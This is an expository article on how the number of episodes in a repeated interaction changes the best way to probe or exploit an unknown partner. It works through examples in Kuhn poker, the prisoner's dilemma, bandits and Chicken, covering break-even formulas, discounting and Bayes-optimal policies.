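# How the number of interaction episodes changes the best way to explore an unknown partner

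## The problem of adapting to an unknown partner in a fixed number of episodes

When an agent plays the same game several times with a player whose strategy it does not know, it has to learn about that player while its results already count. Game theorists and machine-learning researchers both study this problem, under names such as opponent modelling, ad hoc teamwork and peer adaptation. The best way to begin depends partly on how many times the two will play.

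In poker, a player who folds gives up the hand and keeps their cards face down, so players see each other's cards only at a showdown, when they have matched each other's bets and compare hands. Suppose an opponent bets and the player thinks the opponent is probably strong. Calling, or matching the bet, will probably lose more chips than folding, but it reveals the opponent's cards and may show that this person bluffs. With 20 hands left, the player has at most 19 in which to use that information, and the same situation will come up in only some of them. With 150 hands left, the same call against the same opponent may lose little compared with what the player can later gain from the information. Matches against people are usually short. In *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker*, Hoehn, Southey and colleagues (2005) expect perhaps 50 or 100 hands against any one human.

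An *episode* is one complete play of the game, such as one poker hand. The *interaction budget*, N, is the total number of episodes the agent will play with the same *partner*, who may be a teammate or an opponent. The partner follows one of several possible strategies, called *partner types*. The agent does not know which type it faces, so it holds a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each type. Its belief before play starts is the *prior*. Carmel and Markovitch (1998), in *How to explore your opponent's strategy (almost) optimally*, called such a belief a mixed opponent model because it is a distribution over many models of the opponent. To *exploit* is to choose the action with the highest expected reward now, given the current belief. To *probe* is to accept a lower expected reward now in order to learn from the partner's response.

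### A small game to work with

Real poker is too large to analyse by hand, so much of the research uses Kuhn poker, a miniature version from 1950. The deck holds a Jack, a Queen and a King. Two players each put one chip into the pot and take one card, and neither sees the third card. Player 1 then bets one chip or passes. If player 1 bets, player 2 must call or fold. If player 1 passes, player 2 can also pass or can bet, and after a bet player 1 must call or fold. The higher card wins unless someone folds. The winner gains two chips from the loser if a bet was called, and one chip otherwise.

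If we exclude plainly bad moves, two numbers define player 2's strategy: how often they bluff with a Jack after player 1 passes, and how often they call with a Queen after player 1 bets. Each pair of numbers is a partner type. If both equal one third, player 2 is unexploitable and player 1 loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. Player 1 can exploit any other pair. Hoehn and colleagues show that the possible pairs fall into six regions, each with its own best reply, so the agent only needs to learn which region its partner is in.

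An example with invented numbers shows a probe in this game. Player 1 thinks there is a one-in-five chance that player 2 always bluffs with a Jack, and otherwise that player 2 never does. Player 1 holds the Queen and passes, and player 2 bets. The bet raises the probability that player 2 is a bluffer from 1/5 to 1/3, because a bluffer bets with either remaining card and an honest player bets only with the King. Even so, the chance that player 2 holds the Jack is only 1/6, so calling loses 4/3 of a chip on average, while folding loses exactly 1. Folding therefore exploits the current belief, while calling is a probe that loses an extra third of a chip on average.

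Calling lets player 1 see the opponent's card. If it is the Jack, player 1 knows for certain that the opponent is a bluffer, and from then on calling with a Queen is worth one chip more than folding. If it is the King, player 1's belief that the opponent is a bluffer falls back to 1/5, because both types bet a King. In a game this small, player 1 could also fold and eventually identify a bluffer by their higher rate of betting, but a showdown can reveal one in a single hand.

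### What the agent is trying to maximise

The usual objective is total reward over the whole budget. If R₁ is the agent's reward in the first episode, R₂ in the second and so on, the agent looks for the way of playing that maximises

E[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N],

where the expectation averages over the luck of the game, over both players' random choices and over partner types, with each type weighted by its prior probability. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration*, use this objective and point out that each N gives a different problem with its own best strategy.

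The best first move can depend on the number of episodes, N, because a move affects both the immediate reward and the reward from the remaining N − 1 episodes. It affects later rewards by changing what the agent believes about the partner and what the partner remembers. When N is 1, there are no later rewards, so only the exploiting move makes sense. As N grows, the immediate reward stays the same, but the later rewards can grow faster after one move than after another. The best first move for 150 hands therefore need not be the best for 20, and the first 20 hands of a good 150-hand plan may make a poor 20-hand plan. A probe's break-even budget is the smallest number of episodes at which its later gains make up for its immediate loss.

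The number of episodes, N, affects the best way to play only if the agent still has something to learn about the partner or the partner remembers past episodes. If the agent already knew the partner's strategy and the partner ignored past episodes, the same play would be best every time, and doubling N would double the total reward. In the framework of *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning* (Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues, 2021), an optimal agent gathers information about others if and only if doing so raises its expected reward within the horizon.

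Two other objectives look much like this one and lead to different behaviour. Some researchers let the agent explore for a while at no charge. The Stanford AI Lab describes a robot chef that spends its first episode in a new kitchen finding the ingredients, with no duty to cook anything, and has to produce meals only afterwards. Others score the final episode alone, as *Simple Embodied Language Learning as a Byproduct of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) does with a few exploration episodes followed by one evaluation. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, cover all these cases with one formula, which in the present notation is

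E[R_{K+1} + … + R_N],

where K is the number of free episodes at the start. Setting K to 0 gives total reward, and setting it to N − 1 gives the final episode only.

The choice of K determines whether a probe can lower the agent's score. If the first ten hands of Kuhn poker are unscored, player 1 can call with the Queen during those hands without losing anything, and should do so whenever knowing the opponent's card might be useful. Beck and colleagues note that an unscored period encourages riskier exploration for this reason. Such a period suits the simulators that Martin and Sandholm (2020) have in mind in *Efficient exploration of zero-sum stochastic games*. These simulate war games and trading, so losses during practice are fictional and only the final strategy matters. The advice to exploit when few episodes remain applies when every episode counts. An agent with only three episodes,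 all unscored, should use all three to explore, so a result from one kind of experiment can mislead about the other.

### How a partner differs from a slot machine

The textbook model of learning while collecting rewards is the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Each pull shows what that machine paid, and in the standard version earlier pulls do not affect the payouts. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2003) explain in *Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that when other agents are involved, an action still brings immediate reward and teaches the agent about its environment, but it also teaches the agent about the others' strategies and influences what they do later.

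The standard setting for that influence is a *repeated game*, in which the same players play one base game many times and can base their moves on what happened before. The best-known base game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, a player earns more by defecting whatever the other does (5 points instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), yet two defectors each earn less than two cooperators. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row in early 1950, and that the players did not always defect.

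Three strategies for the repeated game are enough to show the difficulty. *Always-cooperate* cooperates in every round. *Tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. *Grim trigger* cooperates until the other player defects, then defects in every later round. John Nash described grim trigger in comments on Flood and Dresher's draft. The table shows an agent's total over five rounds against each strategy.

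| What the agent does | Always-cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates in all five rounds | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Defects once, in round 1 | 17 | 14 | 5 |
| Defects once, in round 5 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Defects in all five rounds | 25 | 9 | 9 |

An agent that cooperates in every round earns the same against always-cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger, because all three answer cooperation with cooperation. It therefore learns nothing about which partner it has met, however many rounds it plays. If the agent defects in the first round, it can distinguish always-cooperate from the other two by round 2. To tell tit-for-tat from grim trigger, it must then cooperate again and wait until round 3 to see whether the partner returns to cooperation. The loss from this test depends on the partner's strategy, which the agent doesn't yet know. Compared with steady cooperation,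 the agent loses 1 point against tit-for-tat and 10 against grim trigger. By contrast, a bad pull on a slot machine gives one bad payout and leaves the machine unchanged.

Defecting in round 5 gains 2 points against each of these partners, because they have no later round in which to respond. So when partners react, the budget affects the best play even if the agent knows exactly which partner it faces.

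A partner's reactions can also help the agent. *ConventionPlay* (2026), a study of teamwork with unfamiliar partners, has its agents play a matrix game in which the two players do well only if they settle on the same convention, and some conventions give higher rewards than others. An agent probes by departing from the partner's current action in the hope that the partner will switch to something better for both. The agent loses rounds by probing, but if the partner adapts, the two can use a better convention for the rest of the game. Those rounds are wasted on a partner who never adapts, and the paper's own method does worse with such partners because it keeps probing for longer.

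Much of a partner's strategy can stay hidden even if the partner never reacts. In Kuhn poker, player 1 has a range of safe strategies that all guarantee an average of at least −1/18 per hand. At one end of the range, player 1 never bets and so never sees how player 2 responds to a bet, however many hands they play. Folds also hide information in poker-like games, because the folded cards are not shown. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (Guo, 2026) describes pairs of opponents who fold and call equally often overall, but one calls more with weak hands and folds more with strong ones. The two require different replies, but a player who seldom forces a showdown may be unable to tell them apart, and more hands played the same way only refine the estimate of their shared average. Estimates based only on showdowns leave out hands that end in a fold,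 so they understate how often the opponent folds with a given card, and a larger sample makes the wrong figure look more certain. Guo proposes deliberately playing some hands through to a showdown.

A single deviation is sometimes not enough, because a partner may begin to cooperate only after the agent has cooperated two or three times in a row. An agent that cooperates only once takes a loss and sees no change in the partner. In one of the games in *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games*, an agent never learned to cooperate with a partner that required two cooperative moves in a row when it planned eight moves ahead, but it did when it planned nine moves ahead.

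### Learning to adapt from many partners

In principle the agent could compute the best plan from its prior, but this is intractable outside very small games. Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) offers an approximation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent improves at one task by trial and error, often over a very large number of attempts. In meta-RL, it trains on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one within a few episodes. To prepare for an unknown partner, the agent trains with a pool of partners, each of which is a separate task. It plays N episodes with one partner, keeping its memory between episodes, then clears its memory and starts again with another. Beck and colleagues call each set of N episodes a trial. In the inner loop, the agent adapts to its current partner, and in the outer loop, the training algorithm adjusts how the agent adapts, based on the reward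 from whole trials. The pool serves as the prior, and nobody has to write a rule for when to probe. If probing in early episodes raises the total reward for the trial, the agent can in principle learn to do it through training. Ma and colleagues trained a Kuhn poker agent this way against 40 randomly chosen opponents. In a further experiment, they varied the number of hands per trial from 20 to 150, and the resulting agents began their matches differently.

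## Why a probe is worth more when more episodes remain

A longer budget raises the benefit of a probe without changing its price. To put this in numbers, suppose a probe in the first episode lowers the agent's expected reward by c. With probability p, the partner's response reveals a type against which the agent has a better reply than the one it would otherwise use, and this reply earns g more in each later episode. If the response reveals no such type, the agent carries on as before. After the first episode N − 1 remain, so the expected benefit is p × g × (N − 1). The probe pays if

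p g (N − 1) > c,

which is the same as

N > 1 + c/(pg).

The right-hand side gives the break-even budget. If the agent gives up 2 points to probe and has a one-in-ten chance of revealing a type worth 1 extra point per episode, the probe breaks even at 1 + 2/0.1 = 21 episodes. On average, probing loses 0.1 points over 20 episodes and gains 12.9 over 150. Doubling the points given up, or halving either p or g, nearly doubles the break-even budget.

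Statisticians studied this trade-off before it arose in game-playing programs. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, asked how someone with two coins of unknown bias and n tosses should choose between them to get the most heads. Robbins also noted that in all such problems, a small preliminary sample gives a poor estimate, while a large one leaves too few observations to benefit from a good estimate.

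### What the formula assumes

The formula makes five assumptions. The agent incurs the loss from the probe only once, and the gain recurs in every later episode. The agent changes its behavior based on what it learns. The partner keeps the same strategy throughout, and the agent knows N.

Any of these assumptions can fail. Against grim trigger, a single defection lowers the agent's payoff in every later round. Partners can change their strategies, and matches can end without warning. If responses are noisy, one probe reveals little about the partner. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, found that above a certain noise level, which depends on the agent's lifetime, it is best not to learn at all.

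The recurring gain, g, must be estimated carefully even when the partner is steady, because it is measured against what the agent would have earned without the probe. In the Kuhn poker example, calling a bet with the Queen costs player 1 an extra third of a chip and exposes a bluffer with probability 1/6. Against a bluffer, each later call of this kind earns one chip more than folding, and the position comes up in a third of hands, so g appears to be 1/3. The formula then gives a break-even budget of 1 + (1/3)/(1/6 × 1/3) = 7 hands.

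But player 1 can also learn after folding. If player 2 bets again the next time player 1 passes with a Queen, the probability that player 2 is a bluffer rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Calling then loses one chip on average, the same as folding, so player 1 can see the card at no extra cost. Calling on the earlier hand reveals the same information only one such hand sooner. That gives player 1 a one-in-six chance of winning one extra chip, worth 1/6 of a chip on average, but it costs 1/3 of a chip. Counting only the hands in which player 1 passes with the Queen, waiting is therefore better by 1/6 of a chip, however many hands remain. A break-even budget of 7 would be right only if player 1 could never identify a bluffer without paying.

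### Information that changes no decision

The premise that information must change the agent's behaviour to be valuable comes from decision analysis. The *value of information* is the rise in expected future reward from acting on what an observation reveals. For people who care only about their average winnings, *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* defines the usual measure as the expected monetary benefit of learning an uncertain outcome before choosing, and cites Schlaifer (1959). The same measure applies to an agent that maximises expected total reward, with reward in place of money.

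Chalkiadakis and Boutilier turn the idea into a rule for learning agents. Suppose the agent could find out the true value of one action. It would change its choice if this action currently looks best but turns out to be worse than the runner-up, or if it does not look best but turns out to beat the current favourite. The gain is the difference in value between the new choice and the old one, or zero if the choice does not change. The agent averages this gain over the possible true values to get the value of the information, then adds that to the action's expected reward before choosing.

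For example, suppose a safe action earns 3 points per episode. A risky action earns 6 against one partner in three and 0 against the rest, so it averages 2, and trying it once loses 1 point on average compared with the safe action. With probability 1/3, the agent learns that it can earn 3 extra points in each later episode, so the probe breaks even with only two episodes. Now suppose the risky action earns 1.5 against half of partners and 2.5 against the other half. The average loss from trying it is the same, and the agent is still unsure of its value. But neither value exceeds 3, so the agent will return to the safe action whatever it learns. The gain g is therefore zero, and the probe isn't worthwhile for any number of episodes.

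The same thing happens with whole strategies. An agent may know that its partner plays either tit-for-tat or grim trigger, but not which. The best reply to both is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, so an agent that has not yet defected gains nothing from finding out. Uncertainty about the partner is therefore a reason to probe only if resolving it could change the agent's reply.

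Chalkiadakis and Boutilier also tested the effect of larger penalties for failing to coordinate. In their game, both players earn 10 if they match on either of two good actions and 2 if they match on a safe one, but they are penalized if they choose different good actions. The agents start out knowing neither the rewards nor how the other will play. With an average penalty of 20, agents that used the rule above settled on a good match in 25 of 30 runs and on the safe match in one. With an average penalty of 100, they settled on the safe match in 23 of 30. The formula predicts this shift, because a larger c takes more future episodes to make up. The larger penalty may not explain the whole difference, though, because the second experiment also had noisier rewards and gave the agents better initial information about them. The rule also overrates probes because it assumes that one trial reveals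 an action's true value, and Chalkiadakis and Boutilier acknowledge that a single trial falls far short of that.

### A worked example in the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can test whether its partner tolerates exploitation. Suppose there is a probability p that the partner always cooperates, and that otherwise it plays tit-for-tat. They play N rounds, where N is at least 3. An agent that does not probe should cooperate until the last round and then defect. Against either type of partner, it earns 3 points in each of the first N − 1 rounds and 5 in the last, for a total of 3N + 2.

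The agent probes by defecting in round 1 and cooperating in round 2. It sees the partner's response only after round 2, so it can't use what it learned until round 3.

Against always-cooperate, the agent earns 5 in round 1 and 3 in round 2. It then knows it can defect safely and earns 5 in each of the remaining N − 2 rounds. The total is 5 + 3 + 5(N − 2) = 5N − 2, which is 2N − 4 more than without the probe.

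Against tit-for-tat, the agent earns 5 by defecting in round 1 and 0 in round 2, when it cooperates and the partner copies its earlier defection. The partner cooperates again in round 3 because the agent cooperated in round 2. The agent then cooperates until the last round and defects there, which earns 3(N − 3) + 5. The total is 5 + 0 + 3(N − 3) + 5 = 3N + 1, which is 1 point less than without the probe.

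On average the probe pays if p(2N − 4) > 1 − p, which rearranges to

N > 2 + (1 − p)/(2p).

The table shows the average change in the agent's total from probing, for three values of p.

| Chance that the partner always cooperates | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 20 rounds | 100 rounds | Shortest match in which probing pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.65 | −0.15 | +0.85 | +8.85 | 12 rounds |
| 0.1 | −0.30 | +0.70 | +2.70 | +18.70 | 7 rounds |
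| 0.2 | +0.40 | +2.40 | +6.40 | +38.40 | 5 rounds |

At p = 0.2 the formula gives exactly 4, so the agent does equally well with or without probing in a four-round match, and probing is better in matches of five or more rounds.

This example has the same structure as the general formula, but the timing is different. Defecting in round 1 raises the immediate reward, and any loss comes in round 2. Over the two rounds together, the agent gains 2 points against always-cooperate and loses 1 against tit-for-tat, so the expected loss is (1 − p) − 2p = 1 − 3p, or 0.7 points when p is 0.1. The agent then gains 2 points per round against always-cooperate in rounds 3 to N − 1, because it would have defected in the last round anyway. That leaves N − 3 useful rounds instead of N − 1. Replacing the 1 in the general formula with 3 gives 3 + 0.7/(0.1 × 2) = 6.5, as before. The break-even number of episodes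 rises when the result of a probe comes late or when some later episodes offer nothing to gain.

The example assumes that p is below 1/2 because above that point the agent does better to defect again in round 2, before seeing how the partner responds to the first defection. Against always-cooperate, the second defection earns 2 points more than cooperating would. Against tit-for-tat, it earns 1 instead of 0 in round 2, but the agent then has to cooperate through another of the partner's defections in round 3, earning 0 instead of 3. This is a net loss of 2 points in a match of four or more rounds. The expected gain and loss are equal at p = 1/2.

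In *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems*, Carmel and Markovitch (1997) built agents that learn a model of their rival in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They found that adding exploration significantly improved the agents' results.

### Why probes belong early

If the agent probes in episode t, it has only N − t episodes left to use the result. The expected loss from making the probe stays the same, but each episode of delay reduces the expected benefit by p × g. So if a probe is worth making, it is best to make it in the first episode. In the prisoner's dilemma with p = 0.05 and 12 rounds, the agent gains 0.05 points on average by probing in round 1. If it starts the same test in round 2, the gain against always-cooperate falls from 20 points to 18, and the agent loses 0.05 points on average.

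This holds as long as waiting brings no other advantage. In the Kuhn poker example, seeing the opponent's card cost player 1 nothing once player 2 had bet again, so player 1 did better to wait. An agent may also do well to wait for an episode in which it would lose little by probing, such as a hand with a small pot.

In the last episode N − t is zero, so no probe is worthwhile, however little reward it sacrifices or however much it reveals. The agent may still take an action that would have been a probe earlier, such as defecting in the last round of the prisoner's dilemma, but it does so for the immediate reward.

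The same point appears in the bandit literature. In a *one-armed bandit* problem, the agent chooses in each round between a machine with an unknown average payout and a known payment. Lattimore (2015), in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, recounts that Bradt and colleagues solved this problem in 1956. Their solution gives the unknown machine an *index* that depends only on the agent's current belief about the machine and the number of rounds left. The agent should keep playing the machine while its index exceeds the known payment.

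In a simple case, the machine pays either 1 in every round or 0 in every round, with equal probability, so one pull reveals which. If the known payment is λ, a pull costs λ − 1/2 on average. With probability 1/2 it leads to a gain of 1 − λ in each of the m − 1 rounds that follow, where m counts the rounds left including the current one. Setting the cost equal to the expected gain gives an index of λ = m/(m + 1). With 99 rounds left the index is 0.99, so the agent should give up a certain 0.98 per round to try the machine. The index is 0.9 with nine rounds left, 2/3 with two, and 1/2 in the last round, which is the machine's average payout. Lattimore notes the same pattern for machines with noisy payouts, where, as the end approaches, the index falls towards the average of the machine's payouts so far.

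One trial seldom shows what a real machine or partner is like, so the number of rounds left also affects how long the agent should persist. Chernoff (1967), in *Sequential Models for Clinical Trials*, considers a doctor who has N patients to treat and can use either a standard drug with a known success rate or a new drug with an unknown one. If the new drug fails every time, the doctor should eventually abandon it, and the number of failures to accept before doing so grows with the logarithm of N. For a standard drug that works half the time, Chernoff's two approximations of this number are about 7 and 9 for 100 patients, and about 20 and 28 for a million. A longer horizon therefore justifies more persistence, but ten thousand times as many patients justify only about three times as many failures.

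### Discounting as a budget

Many models have no fixed N. Instead they multiply the reward from each later episode by a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that the agent maximises

E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …].

A discount factor can represent impatience or a constant chance that the match will end. Suppose that after every episode the match continues with probability γ, whatever the agent has done. Episode 2 then happens with probability γ, episode 3 with probability γ², and so on. If we multiply each reward by the probability that the agent gets to collect it and add up the results, we get exactly the discounted sum. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (2025) derives this result step by step, and *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) credits it to a 1994 work by Puterman.

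The expected number of episodes in such a match is 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). A probe in the first episode now has an expected benefit of

p g (γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = p g × γ/(1 − γ).

Since γ/(1 − γ) equals 1/(1 − γ) − 1, this is the original formula with 1/(1 − γ) in place of N. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 should therefore make the same one-off probes as an agent with 10 episodes. A discount factor of 0.95 is equivalent to 20 episodes, and 0.99 is equivalent to 100.

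Russo (2019), in *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices*, uses the same expression for a trial that reveals everything at once, and calls 1/(1 − γ) the natural time horizon of a discounted problem. Russo proves that, for an option with normally distributed uncertainty, a very patient agent's index approaches the γ quantile of its belief. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 therefore values an uncertain option at roughly the level it thinks the option has a 1 per cent chance of exceeding. Russo stresses that the match is exact only in the limit as γ approaches 1, and that the quantile rule can explore wastefully when rewards are noisy and the horizon is short.

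The equivalence is exact for a probe that loses c now and gains g in every later episode, but only approximate when losses and gains follow another pattern. In the prisoner's dilemma with p = 0.05, the probe loses 0.15 points on average in a match of exactly ten rounds. If the match instead has a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round, it still lasts ten rounds on average, but an agent that does not probe no longer has a known last round in which to defect. It therefore cooperates throughout and expects 30 points. An agent that probes expects 48.2 points against always-cooperate and 29.3 against tit-for-tat. Weighted by their probabilities, the gain of 18.2 and the loss of 0.7 give an average gain of about 0.25 points. The probe does better than in the fixed match partly because the game may end before tit-for-tat can retaliate, and partly because there is no final round in which the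 agent that does not probe would have defected anyway.

A low discount factor can also stop an agent from learning anything, as a small example in *Learning and Type Compatibility in Signaling Games* (Fudenberg and He, 2017) shows. In each period a sender can stay out and receive 0, or enter. One kind of sender gains 2 from entering if the other player, the receiver, responds favourably and loses 2 otherwise. This sender thinks a favourable response slightly less likely than not, so it expects to lose about 0.1 by entering. If it cares only about the current period, it stays out, sees no response, and never has a reason to change its mind. With a discount factor of at least 0.92 (about 12 periods), it ends up entering every time and the receiver responds favourably. The sender needs that much patience partly because the receiver starts by responding unfavourably and has to learn from the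 sender's entries, so the sender must keep entering after early losses.

When an agent has both a fixed number of episodes and a discount factor, the tighter limit determines how much it should probe. Over 150 episodes with a discount factor of 0.9, the episodes after the first have a combined weight of about 9, so the agent should probe as if it had 10 episodes. *Steady State Learning and Nash Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) proves a related result for populations of players who learn about their opponents over finite lives. If lives are long and players are very patient, play comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone.

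The unit of time also matters, because reinforcement-learning programs usually apply the discount to each move, while the budget N counts episodes. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an agent that acts every tenth of a second with a discount factor of 0.95, so its horizon of 20 steps lasts only two seconds. If each episode takes ten moves, a discount factor of 0.99 per move becomes about 0.9 per episode, and the agent looks ahead about 100 moves, or about ten episodes.

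Chalkiadakis and Boutilier compared discount factors of 0.75 and 0.99, equivalent to horizons of 4 and 100 steps, in a game where two players must coordinate on an unrewarded action several times in a row to reach a payoff of 10. At any point they can instead coordinate on another action that gives them 2 points immediately but sends them back to the start. Their agents learned to go for the larger payoff in 3 of 30 runs with the lower discount factor and in 7 of 30 with the higher one. The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few runs it could easily be chance. Even with the longer horizon, most agents failed to find the best policy, although they decided when to explore by approximating the value of information.

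## The Bayes-optimal policy and how it changes with the budget

The break-even formula applies to one probe at a time. A real agent can choose among many probes, repeat or combine them, and use each result to pick the next. The *Bayes-optimal policy* takes all of this into account. It is the way of playing with the highest expected total reward over the whole budget, given the prior.

### The recursion

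The agent's next decision depends on its current belief, b; the part of the history that the partner may respond to, h, such as whether the agent defected in the last round; and the number of episodes left, n. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier combine the belief, the relevant history and the current state of the game into a *belief state*. It also includes beliefs about the game itself, because their agents start without knowing the rewards.

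Let V_n(b, h) be the highest total the agent can expect from the remaining n episodes. Then

V_n(b, h) = max over actions a of E[ r + V_{n−1}(b′, h′) ], with V_0 = 0.

Here r is the reward in the current episode, and b′ and h′ are the belief and the history after it. The expectation weights each partner type by its probability under b. Bayes' rule gives b′ by multiplying each type's probability by the chance that this type would have produced what the agent just saw, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. If an episode has several moves, as a poker hand does, a is a plan for the whole episode.

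The agent solves the recursion from the end. Once it knows V_1 for every belief it might hold, it can work out V_2, then V_3, and so on up to V_N.

### Why the policy needs no exploration bonus

Many learning programs explore by a separate rule, such as choosing a random action now and then or adding a bonus to the estimated value of actions they have seldom tried. The Bayes-optimal policy needs no such rule, as Chalkiadakis and Boutilier point out, because V_{n−1}(b′, h′) already includes whatever the agent can gain from a better belief. If the agent added a bonus, it would count that gain twice and probe too often.

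An observation can never lower the expected total of an agent that uses it correctly. The expected total of any complete plan for the remaining episodes is an average over partner types, weighted by the belief, so it is linear in the belief. V_n is the maximum of these linear functions, so it is convex. The average of V_n over the possible new beliefs is therefore at least its value at the old belief. The difference is the value of the information, which is zero if the same plan is best after every possible observation.

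The policy is optimal on average over the prior, but it may still do poorly with a particular partner. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier warn that a prior that does not fit the real game, or unlucky early observations, can easily mislead the agent. They also see an advantage in the agent's stopping exploration once the expected gain is too small, because it avoids drastic penalties.

### A worked example in the game of Chicken

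Zintgraf and colleagues use Chicken, a game small enough to solve by hand. Two drivers head towards each other, and each must swerve or go straight. The agent's payoffs are as follows.

| | Partner swerves | Partner goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Agent swerves | 1 | 0 |
| Agent goes straight | 8 | −1 |

There are three types of partner. The one-swerve partner swerves if the agent swerved in the previous round. The two-swerve partner swerves only if the agent swerved in each of the last two rounds, and the three-swerve partner only if the agent swerved in each of the last three. If the agent goes straight, the partner's count of consecutive swerves returns to zero. Suppose that the three types are equally likely and that all of them go straight in round 1.

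In round 1 the agent should swerve, because going straight loses a point and doesn't bring any partner closer to swerving. In round 2 the partner swerves with probability 1/3, so going straight earns 8/3 − 2/3 = 2 points on average, while swerving earns only 1/3.

With two rounds in total, the agent should take this gamble, and it expects 2 points.

With three rounds, the gamble still earns 2, but it resets the partner's count, so the partner is certain to go straight in round 3 and the agent earns nothing more. If the agent swerves in round 2 instead, it earns 1/3, and the chance that the partner swerves in round 3 rises to 2/3. Going straight in round 3 then earns 16/3 − 1/3 = 5 on average. This brings the total to 5⅓.

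With four rounds, the agent should swerve three times and then go straight, by which point every type of partner will swerve. Its expected total payoff is 0 + 1/3 + 2/3 + 8 = 9.

With five rounds, the agent swerves in the first two. If the partner swerved in round 2, it must be the one-swerve type, and the agent can go straight, swerve and go straight again, which earns 16 points in the last three rounds. If the partner did not swerve in round 2, the agent should swerve twice more and go straight in round 5. The totals are 17 against the one-swerve partner, 10 against the two-swerve partner and 9 against the three-swerve partner, for an average of 12.

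The table compares the Bayes-optimal total with three others. The always-exploit agent updates its belief correctly but considers only the current round. The best fixed plan is a sequence of moves chosen before the match and followed regardless of what the partner does. The last column is for an agent that knows the partner's type from the start.

| Rounds | Always exploits | Best fixed plan | Bayes-optimal | Knows the type in advance |
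|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2⅔ |
| 3 | 2 | 5⅓ | 5⅓ | 5⅔ |
| 4 | 4⅔ | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| 5 | 7 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| 13 | 28⅓ | 28 | 35⅔ | 35⅔ |

Exploiting is optimal in a two-round match. It falls short of the optimal policy by 3⅓ points in three rounds, 5 points in five rounds and 7⅓ points in thirteen.

A longer match does not always strengthen the case for waiting, however. With six rounds, the agent scores 13 points whether it gambles in round 2 or waits. Gambling catches up because, if the partner is the one-swerve type, the agent has time left for exactly two more cycles of swerving and then going straight.

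### Learning about a partner and investing in its behaviour

In the three-round and four-round matches, the agent gives up 5/3 of a point in round 2 by swerving. The best fixed plan earns exactly as much as the Bayes-optimal policy in these matches, so observing the partner's moves adds no reward, and an agent that could not see them would also swerve in round 2. The swerve can be mistaken for a probe because the agent accepts a lower reward early for a higher one later, and does so only when the match is long enough.

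The agent swerves to change what the partner will do later, which would make sense even with no uncertainty. An agent that knows it faces a three-swerve partner for four rounds should swerve three times, earning nothing, and then collect 8 points in the fourth round. The agent also does not need to swerve in round 2 to see the partner's move in that round, because that move depends on what the agent did in round 1.

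Information first has value at five rounds, where the Bayes-optimal policy beats the best fixed plan by 2 points on average. The whole gain comes from the one-swerve partner, which the agent meets one time in three. Against this partner, the fixed plan of swerving four times and then going straight earns 11 points, while the Bayes-optimal policy earns 17. With thirteen rounds, the value of information rises to 7⅔ points.

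Information is worthless in the four-round match because it arrives too late to use. An agent that knew the partner's type in advance would earn 2 more points on average. But to get the most out of a one-swerve partner, the agent has to go straight in round 2, the same round in which the first evidence about the partner arrives. By round 3 the agent may know the type for certain, but its best reply in the two remaining rounds is the same for every type.

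Sacrificing reward early in long matches but not in short ones therefore doesn't prove that an agent is exploring, because it may be investing instead. Comparing the adaptive agent with the best fixed plan distinguishes the two explanations. If the partner ignores the agent's moves, like a Kuhn poker player with fixed bluffing and calling rates, investment has no value, so only the information gained can justify an early sacrifice. Only investment can justify it when the partner reacts to the agent's moves and its type is already known.

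### Why exact computation becomes intractable

Chicken is easy to solve because there are only three types and none randomises. The agent's belief is always an equal split over the types that remain possible, so a short table covers every case. Without these simplifications, the computation grows quickly with the number of rounds. Each round of a game with two actions per player has four possible outcomes, so there are about 67 million histories over 13 rounds and about a trillion over 20. If partners randomise, many of these histories lead to different beliefs, and the recursion must compute a value for each belief.

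The number of possible types grows even faster. In such a game, a deterministic strategy that reacts only to the last round must specify a move for each of four outcomes, so there are 2⁴ = 16 such strategies, leaving aside the opening move. There are 65,536 strategies that react to the last two rounds and about 18 billion billion that react to the last three. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) notes that learning a partner's strategy as a finite automaton (a machine with a limited number of internal states) is NP-complete, even approximately, so no known method solves every such problem in a time that grows only moderately with its size.

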